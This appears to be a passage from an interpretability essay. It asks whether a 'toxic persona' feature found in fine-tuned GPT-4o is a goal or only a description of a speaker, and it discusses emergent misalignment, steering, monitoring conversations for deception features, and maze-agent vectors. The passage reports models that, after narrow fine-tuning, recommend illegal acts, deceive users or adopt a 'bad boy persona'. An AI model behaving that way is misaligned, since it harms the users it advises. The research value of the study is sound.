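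The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. It also activates on prompts that try to bypass a chat model's safety training by having it play a character. Its vocabulary projection includes "killing", "attackers" and "executions". Steering with it made the original GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and steering against it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar features in four open models, where steering individual features also increased or reduced misbehaviour, depending on the direction.

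The evidence from activation, vocabulary projection and steering fits together reasonably well, but it also fits a feature that describes the speaker as a villain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its representations of characters who would give such advice. The model then behaves as such a character would in other areas too.

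An invented calculation shows how narrow evidence could have this effect. Suppose 1% of speakers are villains, who give bad advice half the time, while other speakers do so 1% of the time. After one piece of bad advice, the probability that the speaker is a villain is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34,$$

and after two it is about 0.96. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it rewards any change that makes the bad advice more predictable. A model that treated the speaker as a villain would also expect villainous answers about money or politics. The feature would then supply a description, and the model's ordinary habit of writing what the speaker would say would do the rest.

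The feature's training history doesn't clearly give it imperative content either. In the experiments with the SAE, GPT-4o learned from fixed examples, so by the earlier argument about pretraining, the feature could not have gained a function from its effects on the replies. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding incorrect answers in reinforcement learning. Its written reasoning sometimes included references to adopting a "bad boy persona". A feature for such a persona could survive because of its effects, but the rewarded effect would be incorrect advice, and harm to people would be a by-product.

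It is also hard to identify one outcome that the toxic persona feature directs the model toward. Steering with it led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. The replies seem more alike in manner than in result. One could test whether the model aims to do harm by having the user say they will ignore any advice that sounds unethical. A model that aims to harm the user should then give advice that sounds respectable, whereas one that is only playing a comic villain should still sound like one.

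The feature can be a useful warning even if it isn't a goal. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature's activation had already risen substantially, though the model still scored 0% on the test of misbehaviour. Across the fine-tuned models in the main comparison, the size of the increase perfectly separated those that misbehaved from those that didn't.

The 2026 follow-up traced the features in the open models to web documents about villainous characters, domination and harm. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The subject matter was therefore not enough by itself, and the form of the examples, or the way a language model phrases them, seems to matter too.

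This search was easier than most searches for goals would be, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew how the models misbehaved, and they had prompts that brought out the misbehaviour and a way to score it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. Someone who didn't know what to look for could have found it there and read its top-activating passages. But to find out which of the 100 features mattered, they would have had to steer with each one and know which change in behaviour to measure.

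### Mistaking a topic or a lever for a goal

With only an input-centric description, a reader can easily mistake a feature about deception for an intention to deceive. A model may need the concept of deception to summarise a novel, recognise a scam, avoid misleading someone, or plan a lie. The label "deception" covers all of these uses, and most of them are harmless.

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 conversations for such a feature. The model deceives the user in 20 of them, and the feature is active in all 20. In another 500, the user asks about a possible scam, and the feature is active in 400. Only 20 of the 420 conversations with the feature active, or about 5%, would involve deception by the model. Removing the feature could also do harm, since the model might become worse at recognising scams. In the blackmail experiment, for example, removing words such as "fake" made the model's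 behaviour worse.

Steering evidence alone can lead to a different mistake, which is treating a feature as a goal because it strongly affects behaviour. The ten features that most strongly controlled misbehaviour in GPT-4o include one for understatement and another for first-person narrative. An active first-person feature is not evidence that a model has a goal of doing harm. Turning it up may move the model away from its usual role and towards fiction, where bad behaviour is more common. The selection procedure tests about 1,000 features and keeps those with the largest effects, whatever the reason, so it is likely to pick out features like these.

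Besides the cheese vector, Mini and colleagues built a "top-right vector" for the maze agent from two versions of the same maze, one of which had a path to a higher point near the corner. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the top right. The vector could represent the agent's aim of reaching the corner, or just the presence of a path further up. If it represented the aim, we would expect subtracting it to make the agent less likely to go to the corner, but it did not.
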